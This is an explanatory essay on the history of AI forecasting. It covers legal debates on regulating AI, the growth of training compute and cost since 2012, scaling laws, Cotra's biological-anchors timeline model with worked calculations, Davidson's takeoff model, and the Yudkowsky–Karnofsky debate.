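Scherer agreed with much of McGinnis's description of AI research and even thought that McGinnis had overstated the resources it needed. Anyone with a computer and an internet connection could contribute. Scherer gives four reasons why AI is hard to regulate before it causes harm:

- the work needs little visible infrastructure;
- its participants may live in different countries and belong to no common organisation;
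- developers combine components that other people designed separately, sometimes years earlier;
- outsiders may be unable to see how the finished system works.

His example is scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning programs. Its users had made more than 18,000 changes by April 2015. On one day that month, nine people made nineteen changes. Those who gave a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India, so a regulator in any one country could reach only some of them.

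Scherer nevertheless concluded that regulation was feasible, because large companies were coming to dominate the field. Google, for example, had paid $500 million for DeepMind in 2014. Although one person could write AI code at home, large companies had more money and skilled staff, an advantage he expected to matter most if computing power proved crucial.

To show how large it might be, he cited an estimate that the brain performs 10^18 operations per second, a hundred times Kurzweil's figure. By the speeds Scherer gives, that was about 30 times as fast as the fastest supercomputer of 2015 and 20 million times as fast as a typical laptop of 2012. He rounds these up to two and eight orders of magnitude. Even if their speed doubled every 18 months, laptops would need 36 years to reach that of the brain. In the meantime, governments and large corporations, both of which regulators can find,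 might be the only ones able to build strong AI.

Both men began by comparing computers with the brain, but Scherer drew the opposite lesson for law. His condition about computing power has largely held for frontier models. The open-source development he described also still matters, especially once others can copy a model or method.

Scherer was also sceptical of McGinnis's grants. He argued that private companies were already investing so much that publicly funded safety research would have little effect alone, and that developers would need a reason to adopt any safer design it produced. He proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Development Act", under which a new agency would certify AI systems as safe. Makers and sellers would have limited liability for harm caused by certified systems, but strict liability for uncertified systems offered commercially, so victims of those systems would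 not have to prove carelessness to be compensated.

This scheme takes effect when somebody sells or uses a system commercially, so regulators do not have to find everyone building AI in a garage. It is weaker against secret government projects and disasters so large that no company could pay for them. Scherer warned that rules that apply only after harm might be ineffective against a catastrophic risk.

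He also left the problem of rival states largely unsolved. Companies could move their work abroad to escape strict rules, and he thought a comprehensive treaty unlikely unless countries already had national rules or agreed that AI posed a global catastrophic risk. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown in frontier AI, proposes "trade throttling" as a way to reach a deal with China on the pace of development. It treats a rival's refusal as negotiable, whereas McGinnis took it as more or less fixed.

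McGinnis noted in 2010 that little legal scholarship dealt with AI, and in 2016 Scherer found "radio silence" on regulating it. A commentary on his article, IEET's *Is Effective Regulation of AI Possible*, blamed the law's tendency to lag behind technology, the libertarian views of many leading developers, and the poor fit between AI and traditional regulation. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) still complained that legal scholars had offered little and that computer scientists dominated the discussion.

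### McGinnis's later position

McGinnis developed the part of his essay about government in a book, *Accelerating Democracy*. In a Law & Liberty interview about the book, also titled *Accelerating Democracy*, he recommended prediction markets, where people bet on future events, as a source of better information for policy. He still held that government must not stand in the way of AI. He was less definite about timing in a 2016 Legal Talk Network programme, where he agreed that machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence but that the timetable was unknown. He cited the victory of IBM's Watson system on the quiz show *Jeopardy* as evidence of acceleration.

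By 2025, McGinnis was measuring progress by how long an AI agent can work competently without interruption. In *America's Bet on AI*, he put this at twenty to thirty minutes that year and expected several hours by 2026–27, then days or even weeks by the end of the decade.

This essay no longer mentions the garage. McGinnis now describes computing infrastructure and electricity as the bottlenecks, and praises an executive order that aims to shorten data centre construction by years by easing environmental rules. But if permits can delay AI by years, governments can slow it after all, at least within their own borders. This change doesn't undermine his argument about rival states, which he repeats with China as the rival.

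He has also changed his mind about what government should pay for. In 2010 he wanted public grants to give friendly AI a head start, but in 2025 he writes that private capital is sufficient to fund AI development and that regulation is the obstacle. He does not return to the grants for friendly AI, although private investors have no obvious reason to fund the safety research those grants were meant to support.

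## 2012 to 2022: training compute outruns Moore's law

Moravec and Kurzweil projected how much computing a fixed sum of money would buy. After 2012, the compute used to train the largest AI models grew far faster than that amount, mainly because developers spent more on each new model, so a forecast based only on the price of computing would have missed most of the growth.

The usual starting point is AlexNet, a neural network that researchers at the University of Toronto trained in 2012 to recognise objects in photographs. It beat its competitors by a wide margin in that year's ImageNet contest. Training took less than a week on two graphics cards (GPUs).

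### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) put the doubling time of compute in the largest training runs since 2012 at 3.4 months, or 11.5-fold growth a year. (The post originally said 3.5 months, as quoted by AI Impacts, and some later texts use that figure.) Compute had risen more than 300,000-fold over the period, while doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold rise. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings, which take 62 months at that pace. This matches the time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

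The chart behind these figures, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covers well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail for an estimate. OpenAI had two ways of making that estimate, and AlexNet shows both:

- **Counting operations.** Passing one image through the network takes 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs. At six operations per pair, including the backward pass, going through 1.2 million images 90 times comes to about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP.
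- **Timing the hardware.** Two GPUs with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each ran for about five and a half days. At an assumed utilisation of 33%, they performed about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

OpenAI aimed for its compute estimates to be accurate only to within a factor of two or three. Because the total rise was so large, a threefold error at one end of the series would change the doubling time by only about 0.3 months. The choice of systems matters more, because the curve follows the biggest experiments, which were not always the most important. OpenAI separately listed some important results that had needed little compute, including the transformer, the 2017 network design on which later language models are based. Training it took roughly a twenty-thousandth of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero.

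OpenAI later added to its analysis systems going back to 1959. The compute used to train them doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law.

### What larger datasets changed

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original trend. It includes systems that advanced the state of the art and were also highly cited, historically important or in notable use. The paper fits exponential curves to the compute used in the systems' final training runs.

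"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" (2022) confirmed that training compute began growing faster around 2010, but found a doubling time of nearly six months, slower than OpenAI had estimated in 2018. The paper also argued that there had been two trends since late 2015. Most systems continued on the existing trend, while large companies began training a few models with 10 to 100 times more compute than that trend predicted. Compute for these large models doubled about every ten months.

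When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so the two datasets don't contradict each other. A single trend may have slowed down after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the explanation that OpenAI had fitted one line through both groups of models, which made the jump to the large models look like faster growth. But their evidence for two groups is thin. They picked out the large models by eye, then chose a statistical cut-off to match, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.

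Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. It also defined frontier models more simply, as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. Its later analysis of 428 notable models extends to September 2025.

| Year of analysis | Systems | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 that used a lot of compute | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
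| 2022 | 19 of all sizes | 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 21 months |
| 2022 | 72 of regular scale | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| 2022 | 16 of large scale | Late 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| 2024 | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| 2024 | Top ten at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| 2025 | 428 notable models | 2010–September 2025 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |

The last row gives the best single figure for long-run growth. Epoch AI's headline figure is 4.4× a year, although the regression on the same page yields 4.7× (90% confidence interval: 4.3× to 5.2×). At either rate, training compute has doubled about every five and a half months since 2010.

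### The AlphaGo problem

Much of the disagreement about the frontier stems from two systems, AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master. By OpenAI's method of counting, they used so much compute that no other system surpassed them for years. Sevilla and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which would suggest that growth had nearly stopped.

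Including the two AlphaGo systems makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards. In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, growth among the top ten slowed around 2018, to 4.2× a year without the AlphaGo systems or 3.3× with them. Sevilla and colleagues ran a similar test on systems that had set a record for compute. From 2016 to 2022, the doubling time was 7.5 months without the AlphaGo systems. It was longer with them, but the paper gives a year in the text and 8.5 months in the table.

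Epoch AI leaves them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which is unusual in machine learning. AlphaGo Zero's training compute depends heavily on whether those games are counted as training. Epoch AI's more recent list gives it 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1,400 times as much as AlexNet rather than 300,000 times. The list doesn't explain the difference, but Epoch AI's documentation allows compute to be calculated from updates to the network, so the lower figure probably leaves out the simulated games.

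By this lower count, the largest system before 2018 was GNMT, a Google translation system of September 2016. It used 14,000 times AlexNet's compute, which amounts to a doubling every 3.5 months over four years. OpenAI's growth rate was therefore accurate until 2016 even without AlphaGo, but the 300,000-fold rise was not. In the three years after GNMT, the record in Epoch AI's list rose by only about a third.

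Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that experiments in the early 2010s were small relative to the hardware available, so researchers could scale them up quickly just by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take time and money to build. If this is right, the 3.4-month doubling time described a period of catching up with available hardware, and there was no reason to expect it to last.

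The slower rate of 4× to 5× a year roughly matches the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Growth at that rate from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020 gives between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. But a forecaster in 2020 would not have known which rate to use. The data available then showed growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the top ten, which gives a range of 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023.

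### More chips, longer runs and bigger budgets

OpenAI's own examples show how the early growth came about. In 2016 Google researchers used 800 GPUs for 28 days to search for better network designs. Compared with AlexNet's training, that was:

- 400 times as many chips;
- a run about 5 times as long;
- chips about 2.7 times as fast.

Together these factors raised training compute about 5,400-fold in four years. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for 70% of the increase and chip speed for only 11%. OpenAI attributed the trend mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014 most researchers used no more than eight GPUs, because few had the infrastructure to train on many at once. New methods then let them divide the work among many more chips, for example by processing much larger batches of data at each step.

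Chip speed has mattered more since 2018. Epoch AI found that among the top ten models the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, the length of runs 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. Run length therefore accounts for about a third of the growth and chip speed for about a quarter. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. Run length cannot keep growing for long, since Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile.

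More chips and longer runs made training more expensive. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of each run as the depreciation of its hardware during the run plus electricity. By this measure, GPT-4 was the most expensive model up to the end of 2023, at $40 million, although its hardware would have cost $800 million to buy. Costs for the top ten models grew 2.4× a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. Google doesn't sell its chips, so their cost had to be estimated, which adds uncertainty. Excluding models trained on them, costs grew about 3× a year.

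These rates give a rough estimate of how much of the growth came from higher spending. If compute grew 4.2× a year and costs grew 2.4×, spending accounts for about 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If costs grew 3× a year, the share is about 75%. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) covers 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and finds that costs grew by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2×, which implies a share of about 80%. That study calculated costs from compute and GPU price-performance, so any error in the price data also affects the share.

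In all of these estimates, increased spending is the largest cause of the growth. If budgets had stayed fixed from 2010 to 2022 and developers had gained only from price-performance, doubling every 2.5 years, compute per training run would have grown about 28-fold. At 4.4× a year, it grew about 50-million-fold. Moore's law had continued for decades because revenue from each generation of chips funded the next, whereas the new trend depended on companies and their investors being willing to pay several times more each year.

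The cost of the final training run also understates the full cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that total compute, including experiments and failed attempts, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Research staff made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost of the four models they studied closely, which include GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### Why developers kept spending

Publicity may have justified some of the early spending. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II. Neither was a product, but both received wide press coverage. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million, and OpenAI could sell access to it.

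A better reason came in 2020, when developers learned to predict what a larger model would gain before paying for it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), trained many language models of different sizes and measured their loss. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token of a text, and lower is better. It followed a smooth curve over many orders of magnitude:

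L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements. The formula applies when the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), separated the effects of model size and data:

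L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They estimated it at 1.69.
- A / N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B / D^β is the extra loss from having limited data, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

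Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Now give the developer ten times more compute and let both the model and the dataset grow by √10, or about 3.2 times. The model then has 221 billion parameters and learns from 4.4 trillion tokens:

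L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

The total loss falls by less than 4%, but the part that training can remove falls by almost 30%. The first model's average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, and the second's to choosing among about six and a half. Another tenfold increase in compute would remove almost 30% of the removable loss that remains. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before, so a developer who wants steady progress along this curve needs exponentially growing compute budgets.

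The two papers reached different conclusions about how to divide additional compute between model size and data. Under the 2020 results, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters but was trained on much less data. Chinchilla did better on most tests with a similar amount of training compute. Developers had therefore wasted some compute before 2022 by making their models too large for their data.

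Neither formula predicts what a model will be able to do. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a small fall in it could come from slightly better spelling or from a new ability to do arithmetic. GPT-3 could write passable computer code, which its developers had not set out to teach it. No value of L marks the arrival of general AI, so using a scaling law and a compute curve to forecast a date requires a further assumption linking loss to ability.

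Epoch AI fits S-shaped curves to the relationship between compute and scores on particular tests, and finds that the curves predict scores fairly well for larger versions of the same model. Predictions become less reliable when the models differ in design or data. The curves also require a test that some models can already partly pass, so they are least useful for abilities that no model has yet shown.

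### A forecast that the money would run out

If the trend depended on budgets, it had to end when nobody could afford the next step. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated when that would be. They extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and priced the compute at what Google charged for renting its AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. The trend called for a training run of just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. After that, a single run would cost as much as:

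- the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, by October 2022;
- the search for the Higgs boson, at $13.25 billion, by May 2023;
- a year of the Apollo programme at its share of today's economy, about $450 billion, by October 2024;
- the entire annual output of the United States by June 2026.

Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year, which is probably too high. By December 2025, a single model on the trend would need every such chip in the world for three years. They also doubted that developers could coordinate so many chips, because chips spend more time passing results to one another as their number grows.

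They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might have broken already. They were right about that. When GPT-3 came out, the level projected from the trend was 20,000 petaflop/s-days, but GPT-3 had used about 3,600. By March 2023, the projected level was about 80 times the compute used to train GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's list, no model reached the level projected for the end of 2021 until xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025.

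They were less accurate about what came next. They expected most progress to come from better algorithms, more efficient hardware and specialized models, and they advised governments to invest in talented researchers instead of outspending rivals on computing. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* likewise found that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. But developers kept increasing compute by 4× to 5× a year and found the money for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run in 2024. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the compute of the top five language models had grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

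The forecast's main weakness was its growth rate. Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling time had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3. But they also put GPT-3 at 600,000 times AlexNet's compute, which over seven and a half years means a doubling every 4.8 months. If the same calculation starts from GPT-3's actual compute and assumes growth of 4.4× a year at constant prices, a training run would cost as much as US output in about 2031, five years later than they projected.

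## 2020 to 2023: turning compute projections into dates for general AI

The best-known attempt to turn compute projections into a date for general AI is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg had worked from the number of operations a brain performs each second, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), whereas Cotra used the total computation needed to train a machine of comparable ability.

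"TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra quantified this as a tenfold acceleration of growth, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the idea is slightly broader than general AI, because a system could lack some human abilities and still transform the economy.

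Cotra needed something she could calculate, so she forecast when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies would together have a transformative effect. Her forecast therefore estimates when the necessary compute will become affordable. Transformative AI could come later if data or training environments were missing, or sooner if a collection of specialised models had the same effect first.

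### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith asked how fast a computer would have to be to run the brain's "software" at human speed, supposing somebody had that software. His central estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's figure of 1998 and a tenth of Kurzweil's. The reasoning, as Cotra summarised it for Filan, goes like this:

1. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another.
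2. Each synapse passes on a signal about once a second.
3. Reproducing what a synapse does with one signal takes one to ten operations.
4. Synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so activity inside the neurons adds little unless it costs a thousand times as much.

Multiplying the first three gives 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s, with 10^15 in the middle. Carlsmith consulted experts on the usual objection, that the brain must do more computation somewhere, and found most of the many possible places implausible. Cotra still allowed for an error of a couple of orders of magnitude in the estimate, which she considered the most important number in her model because every anchor depends on it.

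She then adjusted it in two ways. A transformative model might need only a tenth of the brain's computation, since it need not do everything a person does. But engineered devices are usually worse than evolved ones, by a couple of orders of magnitude on many measures. A camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye and captures less. Together, the adjustments gave a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the brain's rate.

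The second adjustment is shaky. In a comment that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, noted that Cotra compared, among other things, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of her comparisons have little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

### The six anchors

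Cotra had no direct evidence of how much compute training such a model would take, so she used six biological anchors, each a different guess at what "training" a human-level mind involves. The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* and are for 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
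| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |

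The weights are from *Moore's Law*. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. Epoch AI's guide swaps two of the weights, giving the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%.

Cotra's lifetime estimate starts from the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Thirty-two years are about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 operations in that time, only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Cotra thought this estimate was much too low, because machine-learning systems had always needed far more practice than people to learn a task. She also reasoned that if a transformative model cost a million dollars, somebody would have built it already. Her adjustments raised the median estimate by a factor of 10,000.

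**The three neural network anchors.** These follow from a product:

training compute = operations per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person processes in one second, which for text is three or four words. The horizon length is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model's guess at the next word can be checked at once, a game of StarCraft may take ten minutes to produce a result, and an animal's whole life is a single data point for evolution. The number of data points rises with the number of parameters, at a rate Cotra took from existing models.

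For the short horizon, the logarithmic midpoint of the range is about 30 seconds. At 10^16 operations per subjective second, the median of 10^32 FLOP corresponds to about 3 × 10^14 data points, roughly one for each of the model's 300 trillion parameters. Each step up to a longer horizon class raises the median by a factor of about 300. Cotra considered horizon length the second most important unknown, after the brain's computation.

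The genome anchor is based on the size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes, which is far smaller than the number of parameters in a brain-sized network. But each data point is a life of several years, so the total compute is still large. Cotra gave this anchor little weight because nobody builds models this way and similar attempts had not worked well.

To estimate the computation done over the course of evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. She dated the first animals with neurons to 1.2 billion years ago, or 3.8 × 10^16 seconds. A total of 10^41 operations then implies about 3,000 operations per second for each ancestor.

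Cotra called the choice of weights the most subjective part of the exercise. Equal weights gave a similar median date but considerably changed the probabilities for the next five or ten years.

### Two curves and a crossing year

The rest of the model is two curves. Affordable compute in year t is

A(t) = S(t) × P(t)

where S is what a developer will spend on one training run and P is the number of operations a dollar buys. Required compute falls as algorithms improve:

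R(t) = R₂₀₂₀ / 2^((t − 2020) / h)

where R₂₀₂₀ is the requirement with 2020 methods and h is the time in which better algorithms halve it. A transformative model becomes affordable when A(t) reaches R(t).

Cotra's inputs were:

- **Hardware prices.** A dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020. She expected that number to double every 2.5 years until it had risen a millionfold.
- **Spending.** The largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost would then double about every two years. She capped it at 1% of the largest economy's annual output, with the Manhattan and Apollo projects as a guide, and let the cap grow by 3% a year.
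- **Algorithms.** The requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

Cotra based the spending forecast on what technology companies could pay. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and a large company could perhaps borrow another 10–50% of its market value. Cotra concluded that by 2040 a developer could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project, including about $100 billion for computation in the final training run.

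Take the medium-horizon anchor, which has the highest weight, with h = 3 years. In 2025:

affordable: 10^9 dollars × 4 × 10^17 = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

required: 3 × 10^34 / 2^(5/3) ≈ 9.4 × 10^33 FLOP

The requirement is 24 million times the computation that spending can buy. Each year spending rises by a factor of 1.41 and operations per dollar by 1.32, while the requirement falls by a factor of 1.26, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.26 = 2.35. If US output was $21 trillion in 2020, spending reaches the cap in about 2042, at roughly $400 billion, when the requirement is still about nine times too high. Spending then grows by a factor of only 1.03 a year, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 1.03 × 1.32 × 1.26 = 1.71 a year and takes four more years to close. In 2046 the requirement and the computation that spending can buy are both about 7 × 10^31 FLOP.

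The next table changes one input at a time and ignores the limit on algorithmic gains.

| Change | Crossing year |
|---|---|
| None | 2046 |
| Requirement in 2020 ten times lower | 2042 |
| Requirement in 2020 ten times higher | 2051 |
| Operations per dollar double every 3.5 years | 2051 |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years | 2054 |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 16 months | 2039 |
| Algorithms cut the requirement to a third every year | 2032 |

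A tenfold error in the requirement, which sounds enormous, matters less than a moderate error in the speed of algorithmic progress.

The 8.4 years in the table comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* derives replacements for some of Cotra's inputs from the answers of about 30 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. The superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly and hardware prices to fall more slowly than Cotra did, but algorithms to improve somewhat faster. Their numbers moved the full model's median to about 2090, mainly because of the spending forecast. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 had already cost more than that in early 2023.

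### From 2050 to 2040

Cotra did this calculation for a probability distribution of compute requirements spanning about 22 orders of magnitude. She found an 8% chance that the compute for a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, about 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The long-horizon and evolution anchors make the median later than the 2046 in the worked example, as does the 10% probability assigned to requirements above all the anchors.

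Cotra's overall view was close to the model's. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls having put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%. She suspected that the model was too optimistic about the near future, when regulation or other obstacles might intervene, and too pessimistic about the distant future, when researchers would probably have found better methods than scaling up those of 2020.

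The date was also close to other forecasts, which can be reassuring or worrying. In 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052, and an earlier survey of AI experts had given 2062. *Moore's Law* includes Scott Alexander's observation, also from 2022, that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, although their requirements differed by many orders of magnitude. Part of the agreement between the anchors follows from the arithmetic of exponential growth.

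In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, partly because of corrections to her hardware estimates. Her reference chip, Nvidia's V100, was already being replaced in 2020, and its successor performed two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies also paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and utilisation had improved from about a third to about half. Together, these corrections increase the computation per dollar by a factor of 6 to 14. In the worked example, a tenfold gain brings the crossing forward by only four years, so hardware explains less than half of the revision. Cotra had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, systems that could automate research, and she found it more plausible that training with short horizons would be enough. In the other direction, she thought a billion-dollar training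 run by 2025 was a little less likely after that year's fall in technology shares.

### Davidson: AI that speeds up AI research

In Cotra's model, chips and algorithms improve at a set pace until the day a transformative model becomes affordable. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 in which AI systems do a growing share of the research themselves. It runs in a loop:

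1. Spending, chips and algorithms determine the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Effective compute determines what share of the economy's tasks, including research tasks, AI can do.
3. AI takes over those tasks, so research on chips and algorithms speeds up, and investors put in more money.
4. Larger budgets, better chips and better algorithms raise the effective compute of the next run.

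The loop matters most near the end, when AI can do almost all research tasks. Suppose, as a simplified case, that research requires many tasks, none of which can stand in for another, and that AI does its share at negligible cost. When AI can do 20% of the tasks, the researchers move to the remaining 80%, and the work goes 1.25 times as fast. At 50% it goes twice as fast, and at 90% ten times. Davidson's equations are more elaborate but produce the same sharp acceleration as AI takes over the last tasks.

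The dates depend largely on two inputs. The first is the effective compute needed to automate everything, about 10^36 FLOP in the original model. The second is the "effective FLOP gap", the difference in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of all tasks and AI that can do all of them. According to *Takeoff Speeds Update* (Crox, 2025), Davidson weighed seven considerations, including how animal behaviour changes with brain size, and settled on a factor of 10,000. Getting from 1% of tasks to 20% requires another factor of 100.

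Davidson's model put full automation at around 2040, or 2043 in some accounts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, crossing the gap takes about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within a year. The loop has a large effect. Crox puts the original model's growth in effective compute at about 2.5× a year, and at that pace a 10,000-fold increase would take ten years.

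Unlike Cotra's model, Davidson's therefore estimates how much warning people would have between AI that is economically important and AI that can do everything. The 10^36 figure again comes from comparisons with the brain, which are the weakest part of Cotra's model.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, attacked that comparison in a December 2021 dialogue called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. *Moore's Law* quotes his main analogy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that general AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that chips and neurons use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they also use computation in different ways, but researchers understand neither the brain's methods nor those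 of a future AI, so the comparison of computing power looks informative when it isn't.

Cotra's model accounts for better methods with a halving time, h, the time they take to halve the compute required. Yudkowsky replied that methods don't improve by steady halving, and suggested testing the assumption on the past. If two or three years of progress halve the compute needed, then a program using only the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, as *Bio Anchors* quotes him. A language model from before the transformer should have matched GPT-2 with about twice the compute. He found both conclusions absurd. He thought general AI would come from a method that used computation differently, and that researchers would probably find one before brute force became affordable in the 2050s.

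Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had criticised claims Cotra never made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a separate defence of the method, he accepted most of the specific criticisms but still found it useful. He argued that training one enormous model is a brute-force route to general AI. If a cheaper route exists, developers will take it and get there sooner, so the date when brute force becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when general AI arrives. Even a conservative version of the forecast, with prices falling more slowly and much less room for hardware to improve, gave a 50% chance of general AI by 2100.

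Karnofsky's argument works quite well as a defence of the upper limit, since Yudkowsky also expected general AI before the 2050s. But an upper limit can't produce a median date of 2050 without some estimate of how likely the routes that need less compute are, and the anchors don't provide one. His defence therefore keeps the method but gives up much of the meaning of the 2050 date, its most quoted number.

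Another reply, a review posted under Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, separates the structure of her framework from the anchors. It compares the framework to a climate model, which scientists can run with different inputs. Someone who thinks data will be the bottleneck can set a higher requirement for 2020 and let it fall as fast as data collection improves. On this reading, Yudkowsky's objection removes one source for R₂₀₂₀, and the forecaster has to find another. Most later models in this line have kept the two curves.

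Alexander resumed the argument in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He judged that the years since 2020 had mostly favoured Cotra's picture of progress. AI had improved through larger training runs and measurable efficiency gains, and no new method had made those measurements useless. Yudkowsky also seemed to him to be right that general AI would come before 2050, but for a different reason, since deep learning itself had advanced faster than Cotra assumed.

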